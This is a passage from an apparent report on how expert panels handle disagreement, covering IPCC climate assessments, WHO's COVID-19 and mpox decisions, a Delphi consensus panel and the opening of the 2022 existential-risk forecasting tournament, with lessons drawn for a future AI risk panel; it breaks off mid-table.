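The change began with *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020), which combined the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the record of warming since industrialisation, and evidence from ancient climates. The IPCC then adopted roughly the paper's range for climate sensitivity in 2021.

Earlier assessments had tried to find a range that would fit most published estimates. Sherwood and colleagues instead calculated, for each plausible value of sensitivity, how probable all the evidence would be if that value were correct. An invented example with three possible values shows why this can narrow a range that no single study could narrow. In the example, each value is equally probable at the start, and the lines of evidence are independent.

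| | If sensitivity is 1.5°C | If it is 3°C | If it is 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the evidence on physical processes | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of the evidence on recent warming | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of the evidence on ancient climates | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Probability of this value given all three | 7% | 84% | 9% |

No single line of evidence would raise the probability of 3°C above 55%, but multiplying all three together raises it to 84%. An assessor who instead looked for a range that covered all three studies would still include 1.5°C and 5°C. The gain depends on the three lines being independent. If they all rested on the same faulty assumption, multiplying them would count the fault three times and make the assessor far too confident.

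Sherwood and colleagues found that a climate sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of their three lines of evidence. The amount of cooling during the last ice age was strong evidence against anything above 4.5°C. Their main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, less than half as wide as the IPCC's 2013 range. When they varied their assumptions, the range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C.

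Sherwood and Forest attribute the narrowing partly to new evidence and partly to the new method, though Sherwood led the 2020 assessment and so is judging his own work. The method mattered because, as Sherwood and colleagues point out, a scientist usually understands only one or a few of the lines of evidence fully. Many climate scientists had not fully accepted the evidence from ancient climates, because they saw room for error in indirect temperature records. Working through it with its specialists helped make it acceptable. The 2020 assessment is about the best evidence in the climate record that a structured process can narrow uncertainty. But nobody recorded the participants' individual estimates before and after, so it shows that the joint estimate narrowed and only suggests that their beliefs converged.

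Sherwood and colleagues found that switching between two priors, each with advocates, could move one end of the range as much as dropping an entire line of evidence. Climate scientists also lack a common prior, but unlike AI experts, they have enough evidence to make the remaining difference fairly small.

The agreement was not complete. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis applied much the same method with different inputs and got a lower and narrower range. He called some of the original choices errors. Sherwood and Forest replied that these were differences of opinion about method and priors, and had little effect on the result. Their main objection was that Lewis had rejected the possibility that the recent geographical pattern of ocean warming makes past warming a poor guide to the future. They also criticised several other studies for publishing ranges that were too narrow, because each picked one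 plausible set of assumptions and ignored the rest. The shared method made the disagreement easier to locate, but it did not force anyone to drop a disputed assumption.

### Did the consensus range hide a wider spread?

A consensus range could conceal what its authors believe, and researchers can test for this with expert elicitations. The CCSP, a US government climate research programme, noted in a draft report (2008) that elicitations avoid the group interactions that may constrain discussion of extreme views.

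In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists. They found more disagreement than consensus documents usually conveyed, except on climate sensitivity. Most of the experts gave sensitivity estimates compatible with the published range, although one expected far less than 1°C of warming, well outside it. The range therefore did not conceal widespread disagreement about sensitivity, but it did leave out this dissenter's view.

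For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face. Ten of them gave a probability above 17% that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, the top of the IPCC's "likely" range. Zickfeld and colleagues chose 17% because a "likely" range can leave up to 34% of the probability outside it, or 17% on each side if split evenly. By that reading, most of the experts thought high values more probable than the IPCC's text implied.

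Someone who gave 25% to values above 4.5°C and 5% to values below 2°C could still have signed a statement that the value was "likely" between the two, because the remaining 70% is enough for "likely". The statement would be accurate, but readers could not tell from it that most of this person's doubt was about the higher, more dangerous values.

The experts also differed about warming between 2000 and 2050. Assuming a moderate rise in greenhouse gases and other influences, their median estimates ranged from 0.8 to 1.8°C. Some of the ranges containing the middle half of an expert's probability did not overlap, so some experts considered improbable what others considered typical. All 14 nevertheless named the response of clouds as the main source of their uncertainty, which gives researchers a shared problem to work on.

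Interviews also have weaknesses. Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, question whether a single set of probabilities can represent what a climate scientist knows. An expert may say 20% because an interviewer wants a figure, but consider 10% or 40% just as defensible. Some of the spread between experts would then reflect differences in how they turn vague opinions into numbers.

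### The ice that the 2007 report left out

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres. In 2001 IPCC authors judged that it would stay stable throughout the twenty-first century, and they gave a highly uncertain upper limit for how fast it could disintegrate in the longer term. New observations then undermined this view. In 2002 much of the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating sheet along the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster into the sea. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce the collapse or the acceleration.

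The scientists writing the next report, due in 2007, knew that their models were missing something but did not know how much it mattered. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues) lists four options they had. They could have used the models anyway and explained the faults. They could have made rough estimates in several ways and published them all, although much of that work had not yet passed peer review. They could have presented their total as a probable lower limit. They chose the fourth option, which was to calculate what they could, including the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, and assume that ice would keep flowing from the ice sheets at about its recent rate.

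The result was a projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, with the caveat that this excluded rapid future changes in ice flow. The summary reported that there was "no consensus on their magnitude" (passage reproduced in RealClimate, 2007). It also said that larger rises could not be ruled out, and that faster ice flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper figures if it increased in step with temperature.

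Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) noted in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was narrower than its 2001 range and had a lower upper limit, although scientists had just become less sure about the ice sheets. To see how this can happen, suppose that one cause will add between 20 and 40 centimetres and another between 0 and 100. The total is between 20 and 140. If a committee can't agree on the second cause and leaves it out, it publishes a range of 20 to 40, so its disagreement makes the report look more precise. In the IPCC's case, better information about some of the other causes also helped to narrow the range.

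Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer interviewed people involved in the assessment, and none of them mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) prints long extracts from their study. The IPCC authors said that they gave no figure mainly because of the new observations. The organisation of the work also contributed, as the IPCC had changed the writing teams and rearranged the chapters since 2001. The rules did not require the authors to omit an estimate, since other teams working on the same assessment handled disagreement differently. Those who wrote about climate sensitivity showed the full spread of estimates, and those who wrote about the effects of climate change gave a range for the long-term loss of ice and stated their confidence in it.

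Other researchers then asked experts directly, using structured expert judgement, a form of elicitation that *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (Curry, 2016) also describes. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the organisers know. Experts whose ranges are narrow and usually contain the right answer get more weight in the combined estimate. In 2013 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published a pooled estimate that the ice sheets would add 29 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84. The 84-centimetre figure, for the ice sheets alone, was higher than the top of the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise from all causes.

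Bamber and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts and published the results in 2019. For 5°C of warming, the experts' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. The paper reported that expert uncertainty had grown since the IPCC's 2013 assessment, mainly because of uncertainty about how ice might flow. Research had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, but six more years of observation and better models had made the experts less sure about ice, by revealing ways for the sea to rise that earlier estimates had barely considered.

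In 2021 the IPCC reported both the sea-level rise its experts agreed was likely and a higher one they disputed. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, and added with "low confidence" that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. The summary's graph shows this possibility as a dashed line above the likely range, labelled "low-likelihood, high-impact". The IPCC based it partly on the elicitation by Bamber and colleagues and partly on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. The experts still disagreed about how probable such a rise was, but they agreed that planners should know about it, and governments approved the statement in their line-by-line review.

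### Do consensus procedures understate extremes?

Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the 2007 omission was typical. The emphasis on consensus had helped early IPCC reports establish that scientists agreed on the basics. Once governments accepted the basics, they argued, a full account of the uncertainty became more useful. A consensus number leads readers to focus on the expected outcome, while the warnings about what it leaves out are hard to find or disappear from the summary. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, a critic of the IPCC's approach gave the example of the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, who had been telling audiences that sea-level rise was no big deal and citing the consensus range as support.

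Research on the ozone layer provided a precedent. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss using chemical reactions between gases. Most had discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, and nearly all their models left these out. In 1985 researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which turned out to depend on such reactions. In passages that Grist reprinted, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed fewer full assessments and more short reports on particular dangers, perhaps by competing teams. Competing teams would at least make a disagreement visible, because each would have to publish a number.

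Brysse and colleagues argue more broadly that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. The habit comes from values that usually serve science well, such as restraint and scepticism, and outside criticism reinforces it. In 1992, for example, NASA researchers warned that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said that the agency would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the Antarctic hole, suggested in an interview that the IPCC's scientists had often privately expected worse than they wrote. The climate modeller James Hansen (2007) made a similar complaint about scientists' reticence on ice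 sheets.

As evidence, Brysse and colleagues compare old projections with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. But global temperature rose within the range the IPCC had projected in 2001, and the first IPCC report, in 1990, had projected too much warming and too much sea-level rise. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they have few cases and that other causes could explain the pattern. The evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 critique, the interview study and the paper on least drama, and Oreskes and O'Reilly co-wrote the last two.

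A reply in *Science*, summarised in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), rejected the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk, and called several of the critics' statements misleading. Some of those responsible for the 2007 report said in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out a precise figure, but a weaker one of how they presented the rest, because a reader who remembers only "18 to 59 centimetres" misses the caveat that makes the range accurate.

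Caution about extremes can also be right. Brysse and colleagues complain that scientists did little to follow up a 2005 experiment that ran a simplified climate model thousands of times and found a nearly 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 8°C. The later evidence from the last ice age counts strongly against a sensitivity of 4.5°C or more. So the same reluctance to feature dramatic results misled readers about the sea but probably served them well on sensitivity. Publishing every alarming estimate would not have helped readers in 2007 judge which to believe.

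Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC for overconfidence, saw no misconduct in the decision on the ice, but would have preferred the authors to show the full range of plausible scenarios. Oppenheimer, who is far more worried about climate change, wanted much the same. People who disagree about a risk can therefore still agree on how an assessment should report their disagreement.

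### Experts and the public

Disagreement among climate scientists and political argument about climate change can move in opposite directions. Brysse and colleagues observe that accusations of alarmism became more frequent after the 2007 report, although the evidence for human influence on the climate had grown. *Anchoring doubt*, an essay on the blog Making Science Public (2015), describes how some doubts lost their connection to the research and became tied to politics. Scientists can reduce their own uncertainty about clouds without affecting these doubts, because the doubts never depended on clouds.

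Van der Sluijs (2010) argues that the IPCC's consensus approach gave too little space to scientific and political dissent, and that this helped politicise climate science. On this view, critics who didn't see their objections in the reports raised them in public instead. The argument is plausible, but it draws largely on the Dutch debate, and industries and parties with an interest in the outcome would have had reasons to attack the science whatever procedure the IPCC used.

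More recently, a technical revision quickly became a political issue. Researchers have stopped using a scenario with very high emissions, and Donald Trump posted about the change. Detlef van Vuuren, who develops such scenarios, told Carbon Brief (2026) that the change had been an easy target for opponents of climate policy. Van Vuuren also said that the warming associated with the scenario still could not be ruled out, because warming also depends on climate sensitivity.

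### What carries over to a faster field

The scientific consensus on climate change predates the IPCC. Pearce and Mahony (2023) recount that scientific conferences produced strong consensus statements in the mid-1980s, before governments founded the panel, and they urge caution about transferring its model to other issues. An AI panel that copies the IPCC's procedures would start without that broad agreement, and its authors might have to spend their time negotiating over basic questions.

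The evidence also differs, because climate scientists could test their estimates of climate sensitivity against an ice age and more than a century of measured warming. There is no comparable record of societies that built highly capable AI, so a panel that combined several lines of evidence on AI catastrophe would mostly be combining arguments. Many of these arguments share assumptions about, for example, whether AI systems will have aims of their own. Treating them as independent would make the panel's range of estimates too narrow.

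The slow pace of assessment is a further difficulty. The IPCC publishes its main assessments every six or seven years, and in late 2025 governments again failed to agree on a timetable for the next ones (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Some wanted them in time for a review of the Paris climate agreement in 2028, while others wanted more time to examine the drafts. That pace is tolerable for a quantity like climate sensitivity, which hardly changes while people study it. But the two rounds of review alone take about four months, and in that time AI companies may release several new models that make the evidence in a draft out of date.

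The ice-sheet case is easier to apply to AI. A panel might agree on the harm from AI-assisted fraud but not on the chance that people lose control of AI systems. If it published an estimate of total harm that covered only fraud, readers would take the disputed part to be zero. It could instead ask each author privately for an estimate before drafting starts, publish the spread, and mark the disputed part as the IPCC did for ice sheets in 2021. Asking the same people again at the end would show whether writing the report together had changed their minds, which no IPCC report has been able to show.

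## Pandemic assessments since 2020

When COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) had to advise governments within weeks, not the years the IPCC takes, on questions on which its experts disagreed. Better measurements could answer some of these questions. Others depended on records held by the Chinese government, or on how people weighed harms such as stigma against benefits such as faster funding.

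### How the virus spreads

In the first months of 2020, WHO told the public that the virus travelled in droplets from coughs and sneezes (Medical Xpress, *WHO clarifies terminology for air-transmitted pathogens*, 2024). On 28 March it posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne and called the contrary claim misinformation. Its early advice emphasised washing hands, cleaning surfaces and keeping a distance more than masks and ventilation.

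Researchers who study airborne particles thought that people were also inhaling the virus in aerosols, finer particles that float and build up indoors. A group of them made this case to WHO on a video call in April 2020. In July, two of them, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, published an open letter with the support of 239 scientists. Within days, WHO conceded that it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. But it did not use the word "airborne" on its public page about transmission until 23 December 2021, according to *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (Lewis 2022).

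Some of the early evidence fitted both views. In March 2020 a singer with symptoms attended a choir practice in Washington state, and as many as 52 of the other 60 people there fell ill. An aerosol researcher would attribute the outbreak to infectious air filling the room. But the singers had sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs, so a doctor who expected droplets could explain it too.

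The two groups also defined airborne spread differently. WHO's convention was to call particles wider than 5 micrometres droplets and smaller ones aerosols. If someone breathed in a 20-micrometre particle while talking to a friend across a table, a physicist might call this airborne spread because the particle floated and the person inhaled it, while an infection-control doctor might call it droplet spread because the particle was large and the friend was near. They could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the disease was airborne. The disagreement had practical consequences because hospitals take costlier precautions against airborne diseases.

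The membership of WHO's expert group probably did more to delay the change. Trish Greenhalgh, a health researcher at Oxford, told Lewis that members of the infection-control group had relied on their medical training and the prevailing medical view of how respiratory diseases spread. The timing supports this explanation, since the outside scientists had set out their main case by July 2020 and WHO took another 17 months to adopt their word. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist during the dispute, later said the change should have come much earlier (Nogrady, 2024).

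The epidemiologist May Chu defended WHO by saying it is conservative to avoid giving advice that later proves wrong. That is a good reason to say "we don't know yet", but in March 2020 WHO had issued a flat denial, which proved wrong.

The denial also made the correction harder. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told Lewis that being reluctant to change one's mind is different from being reluctant to tell people that one has changed it. He said health organisations fear losing credibility if they admit a mistake. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from WHO's wording in 2021 whether its experts still believed the old account or had privately given it up.

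In April 2024, WHO and four public health agencies announced a shared vocabulary in WHO's *Leading health agencies outline updated terminology for pathogens that transmit through the air* (2024). The new term "infectious respiratory particles" covers particles of every size and is meant to replace the old division between droplets and aerosols, according to Respiratory Therapy. This settled the dispute over definitions, but it came more than two years after WHO had changed its position, so it can't have caused that change. The agencies left open when a hospital should hand out tight-fitting masks.

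### Where the virus came from

Doctors identified the first known cases in Wuhan, a Chinese city with both a market that sold live wild animals and a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. In early 2021, 17 Chinese and 17 international experts carried out a joint study there for WHO and China. They rated four possible routes into the human population:

| Route | Rating in the 2021 joint study |
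|---|---|
| From bats or similar animals through another species | Likely to very likely |
| Directly from an animal | Possible to likely |
| Through frozen food | Possible |
| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely |

WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on the day of publication that the team had not examined the laboratory route thoroughly enough. Fourteen governments complained about the team's access to data and samples. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained viable. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, told Danish television that the Chinese side had agreed to mention the laboratory route only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. By his account, negotiation as well as scientific judgement shaped what the report said about that route.

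China kept citing the joint study's rating after it was criticized, and used this early conclusion, based on limited access, to argue against further access. It refused WHO's proposal for a second phase that would include laboratory audits. When American agencies raised the laboratory hypothesis again in 2023, China's foreign ministry replied that the joint study had already reached an authoritative conclusion.

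WHO also set up a new 27-member expert group, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). After more than three years, SAGO published WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), which called an animal origin the best supported hypothesis. China had not supplied the hundreds of genetic sequences and the laboratory safety details that SAGO had requested. SAGO's chair, Marietjie Venter, described a laboratory accident as speculative but said that the group could neither confirm nor exclude it, according to the Saudi Gazette. This was a weaker dismissal than the "extremely unlikely" of 2021, although the favoured explanation was the same.

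SAGO did not reach a consensus, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025). CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* notes that the member from Brazil resigned and those from Russia, China and Cambodia left their names off the report. Readers cannot infer from a missing name which hypothesis that member preferred. Twenty-three of the original 27 members later restated the main finding in Nature's *COVID's origins*, which suggests that the same four did not take part.

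People outside the group mostly found what they had expected in the report. A critic quoted in Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) thought it added "almost nothing" to the work of independent investigators. In The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent the next pandemic* (2025), four scientists who had argued for a natural origin since March 2020 took the report as support for their view.

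Experts with access to classified information split as well. By early 2023, the FBI favoured a laboratory leak with moderate confidence and the US Department of Energy with low confidence, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, according to GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab-leak fiasco*. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it judged a laboratory origin more likely, also with low confidence.

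A formal scoring system did little to narrow the disagreement either. Raina MacIntyre and colleagues applied one to the origin of COVID-19, and the result favoured an unnatural origin. A critic told BBC Science Focus (*COVID-19 more likely originated from a lab than animals, bold new study claims*) that raters would probably get whichever answer they already believed. MacIntyre accepted that the scores depend on the raters, but expected both origins to remain plausible whoever did the rating.

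### What experts believed about the origin

*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 168 scientists from 47 countries. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident 21%, but about a fifth considered an accident more likely. These figures fit a division into two camps better than mild doubt shared by most respondents. For example, if the fifth who favoured an accident gave it 70% on average, the rest must have averaged about 9%.

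The survey has weaknesses. Only 15% of the 1,138 scientists invited gave usable answers, and virologists and epidemiologists supplied 90% of those, as Biosafety Now's *Specialist Opinion* points out. Most respondents did not know of DEFUSE, a 2018 proposal to collect and modify bat coronaviruses, which supporters of the laboratory hypothesis consider central. A third of respondents claimed to know a paper that the researchers had made up. The idea for the survey came from a film-maker who wanted hard data on what experts thought, but people then disagreed about the survey too. On social media, some praised it and others called it a "fake study", according to Medical Brief.

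Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports the views of more than 50 superforecasters, who began considering the same question about COVID-19's origin in December 2023. After long online discussions, they put the probability of a natural origin at 74% on average. This was almost the same as the specialists' average, although the specialists had answered without discussion. Each group reported its views only once, so the averages can't show whether disagreement was shrinking.

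### A debate for $100,000

A public debate offers better evidence of how people respond to opposing arguments. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which uses explicit probability calculations to analyse public controversies. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, took the bet and argued that the virus had a natural origin.

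The two men agreed on two judges. One had trained in microbiology and immunology, and the other had trained in applied mathematics and had experience modelling viruses. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides presented their arguments for an hour and a half and then took questions for three hours. The judges each spent about 100 hours on the case and published long written reasons, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*.

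Both judges decided for Miller. A prediction market on the winner had started at 70–30 in favour of the laboratory side and swung towards Miller as the videos appeared. The blog's author went from about 50% to 90% confidence in a natural origin. Wilf didn't change his mind, and by the end of the debate Rootclaim had published a higher probability for a laboratory leak than it had started with.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to weigh the fact that many of the earliest known cases were linked to the market. Miller reasoned that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in the city, and about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market. Wilf replied that any outbreak is likely to be noticed at a busy market, and that even a natural outbreak would seldom start at this one. The table compares the two arguments, starting from even odds. For Miller's side, it uses a factor of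 10,000, which requires assuming that a natural outbreak would almost certainly appear at the market.

| | Miller's argument | Wilf's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early cluster at the market if the origin is natural | Near 100% | Below 3% |
| Chance of the same cluster if the virus leaked | 0.01% | At least 1% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of a natural origin | About 10,000 | Below 3 |
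| Probability of a natural origin, starting from 50% | 99.99% | Below 75% |

Miller and Wilf both knew where the cases were, and both counted the cluster as evidence for a natural origin. Miller considered it nearly decisive, while Wilf thought other evidence could easily outweigh it.

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blamed the debate's format for the verdict. Wilf argued that Rootclaim had moderated its figures to allow for errors in its reasoning, and Miller had not. Judges who could not choose between the two sets of figures would end up somewhere in the middle, which favoured the side with the more extreme figures. Miller's most extreme odds were a joke at Rootclaim's expense, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. But both judges wrote that their calculations only supplemented their ordinary reasoning, and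 one of them doubted that such calculations suited the question. Wilf's objection therefore probably doesn't explain the verdict.

The debate seems to have shifted some viewers' opinions, but the loser's position hardened, even though the loser had accepted the rules, judges and stakes in advance. Generalising from one blogger and one prediction market is risky, and the market's traders were betting on the verdict rather than on the origin. Still, an audience with no public position to defend may be easier to persuade than the participants.

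New data could still narrow the disagreement that remained after the argument. If investigators found the virus in a stored sample from an animal sold at the market in 2019, or in the laboratory's records from before the outbreak, even people who calculate as differently as Miller and Wilf would have to revise their estimates substantially in the same direction. A panel on AI risk can face a similar lack of evidence, because AI companies hold the test results for models they haven't released. Its members may stay divided because they can't see those results, however well the panel runs its discussions.

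### Yes or no on an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty among WHO's member states, the Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". A committee of outside experts first advises on whether an outbreak is extraordinary, threatens other countries by spreading internationally and may need a coordinated response. The committee must give a single yes-or-no answer, so a member's no vote doesn't show whether they found the case for an emergency slightly too weak or absurd.

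The committee on the new coronavirus first met in January 2020 and split over whether the outbreak was an emergency. Several members objected that the system allowed no intermediate answer. When the committee met again a week later, the virus was spreading from person to person in several countries outside China, and the members agreed that it was an emergency. They may still have differed about how bad the outbreak would get, but the new cases were enough to convince the doubters that it qualified.

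New cases did less to resolve the dispute over mpox, then called monkeypox, in 2022. In June the committee voted 11 to three against declaring an emergency, according to Fortune (2022). The outbreak then grew from about 3,000 cases to more than 16,000 within a month. In July the committee met for seven hours and was still against a declaration, by nine to six, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency after expert panel fails to reach consensus*. The new evidence had raised support for a declaration from 21% to 40% of the votes, which left the committee more evenly divided.

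WHO (2022) published both sides' arguments. Supporters said that the outbreak met all three criteria, that cases were rising in more and more countries, and that a declaration would bring money and fairer access to vaccines. Opponents pointed out that WHO's assessment of global risk had not changed since June and that the disease was usually mild. They added that most cases were among men who had sex with several men, whom health services could reach with targeted measures. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime.

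Supporters and opponents of a declaration both appealed to the interests of the same people. Supporters spoke of a moral duty towards communities that had suffered in the early years of HIV, and thought WHO should deal with stigma rather than let it prevent a declaration. Researchers could study whether declarations cause stigma, though not in time for a vote. But how much stigma to accept in return for more vaccine is a question of values that can't be settled by a higher case count.

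On 23 July Tedros declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support (The Conversation, 2022). He argued that the disease had spread quickly through new modes of transmission that scientists did not yet understand well (Health Policy Watch, *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak*, 2022). Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, found the committee's vote "baffling" because the criteria seemed so clearly met.

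WHO handled this disagreement better than the one about airborne spread. In June the committee set out nine considerations for reassessing the outbreak. It reviewed them in July and found that two had changed significantly, so members could change their votes without admitting a mistake. WHO also published the opposing arguments and the vote, which let readers see that the Director-General had overruled a divided committee.

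### A panel of 386

The largest attempt at a scientific consensus on COVID-19 was a Delphi study in *Nature*, *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat* (Lazarus, Romero and colleagues, 2022). Its panel had 386 experts from 112 countries and territories. Four chairs picked a core group of 40, 29 of whom they knew well. The core group suggested people from its own professional networks, and the organisers searched for published authors in countries not yet represented. They invited 696 people in all.

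The panel voted on 41 statements over three rounds and on 57 recommendations over two. A statement or recommendation passed if at least 67% of those who felt qualified to answer agreed or somewhat agreed with it. Average agreement with the statements rose from 89% to 90% and then to 96%, and with the recommendations from 93% to 98%. Counting partial agreement as agreement hides some reservations. Only 57% fully agreed that blaming unvaccinated people distracts from governments' responsibility, but another 31% somewhat agreed, so the statement passed with 88%.

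Lazarus and colleagues regard the rising agreement as a strength of the method. But the organisers revised the statements between rounds, after receiving 1,409 comments on the first drafts alone, so the panellists were not judging the same sentences each time. Dropout probably contributed less to the rise. About 328 panellists answered the second round and 317 the third. Even if the 11 lost respondents had all been dissenters, agreement would have risen only from 90% to about 93%, half the actual increase.

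92% of panellists fully agreed that the virus is airborne, and nearly all the others somewhat agreed. The panel included Morawska, Greenhalgh and other prominent supporters of the airborne view, so it was no more neutral a sample of the experts in the original dispute than WHO's infection-control group had been. That does not make its answer wrong, since the evidence had grown a good deal by 2022.

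Disagreement was greatest on questions that involved values. Eighteen per cent opposed considering further economic incentives for vaccination, and 16% rejected a statement that people capable of making decisions have the right to decide about vaccination even against medical advice. Of the six recommendations with at least 5% disagreement, four concerned using government power to regulate or enforce.

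Critics mainly objected to the choice of panellists. *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* (Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues, 2024) compared the panel with the published membership of groups that campaigned for "zero COVID", the policy of eliminating the virus rather than limiting its spread. At least 14 of the 40 core members and 73 of the 367 named panellists had taken part in such campaigns, but only two had declared it. The critics estimated that leading campaigners made up less than 1% of the scientists who had published on COVID-19.

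Kepp and colleagues also found that none of the panellists were among the most cited 2% of researchers in economics, psychology or the social sciences. The core group included specialists in law, policy and ethics, so these subjects were not absent. But many of the recommendations involved economic costs and public behaviour, and the organisers had not done a systematic review of the evidence, which might have made up for gaps in the panel's knowledge.

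Five of the more than 60 critics had signed the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 open letter against lockdowns, and the blog Science-Based Medicine accused the group of stacking its own list of authors. But the five had declared their interest, and the group's makeup does not change its count of the panel's campaigners.

That count matters more because the panel agreed so early. The average statement had 89% support in the first round, 22 points above the threshold, before anyone had seen a colleague's answers. The later rounds and the rewording added seven points. Most of the agreement therefore existed before the Delphi process could have changed anyone's mind, whether it reflected the evidence or the way the organisers had chosen the panel.

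## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

Most members of the COVID-19 panel already agreed when its first round began, whereas participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) started out disagreeing widely. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and offered participants money to debate their differences. The 169 participants estimated the probabilities of human extinction and other disasters, and revised their forecasts over months of debate. The organisers collected forecasts from the start, so they could check whether the disagreement had narrowed.

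### Four stages and two kinds of reward

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback arrives slowly and good short-run indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some summaries swap the two figures, but the organisers' working paper lists the 80 experts by field. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, nine on climate and 15 on long-run risks generally. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people willing to spend months on the project.

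In the first stage everyone forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued again and revised their forecasts. Finally, each merged team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

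The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the ones about catastrophe and extinction, and each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost.

For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set aside money for bonuses under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Nobody can usefully promise a bonus that depends on what happens by 2100, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what others will answer. Participants gave their own estimate, which earned them nothing, and then predicted the answers of the superforecasters and of the experts in the field. Suppose a participant puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, but expects superforecasters to answer 1% and experts 5%. The participant expects to earn the most by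 predicting 1% and 5%, and loses no money by keeping their own estimate at 10%.

Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring works. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and others paid one group for accuracy on short-run questions, paid another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and offered a third no reward. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid one. But the XPT's headline figures for 2100 are the unpaid estimates. The organisers also gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful, which directly rewarded persuading others but not changing one's own mind.

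### What the two groups forecast

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The expert figures include only experts in the relevant field, except in the two rows for all causes, where they include every expert.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
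|---|---|---|---|
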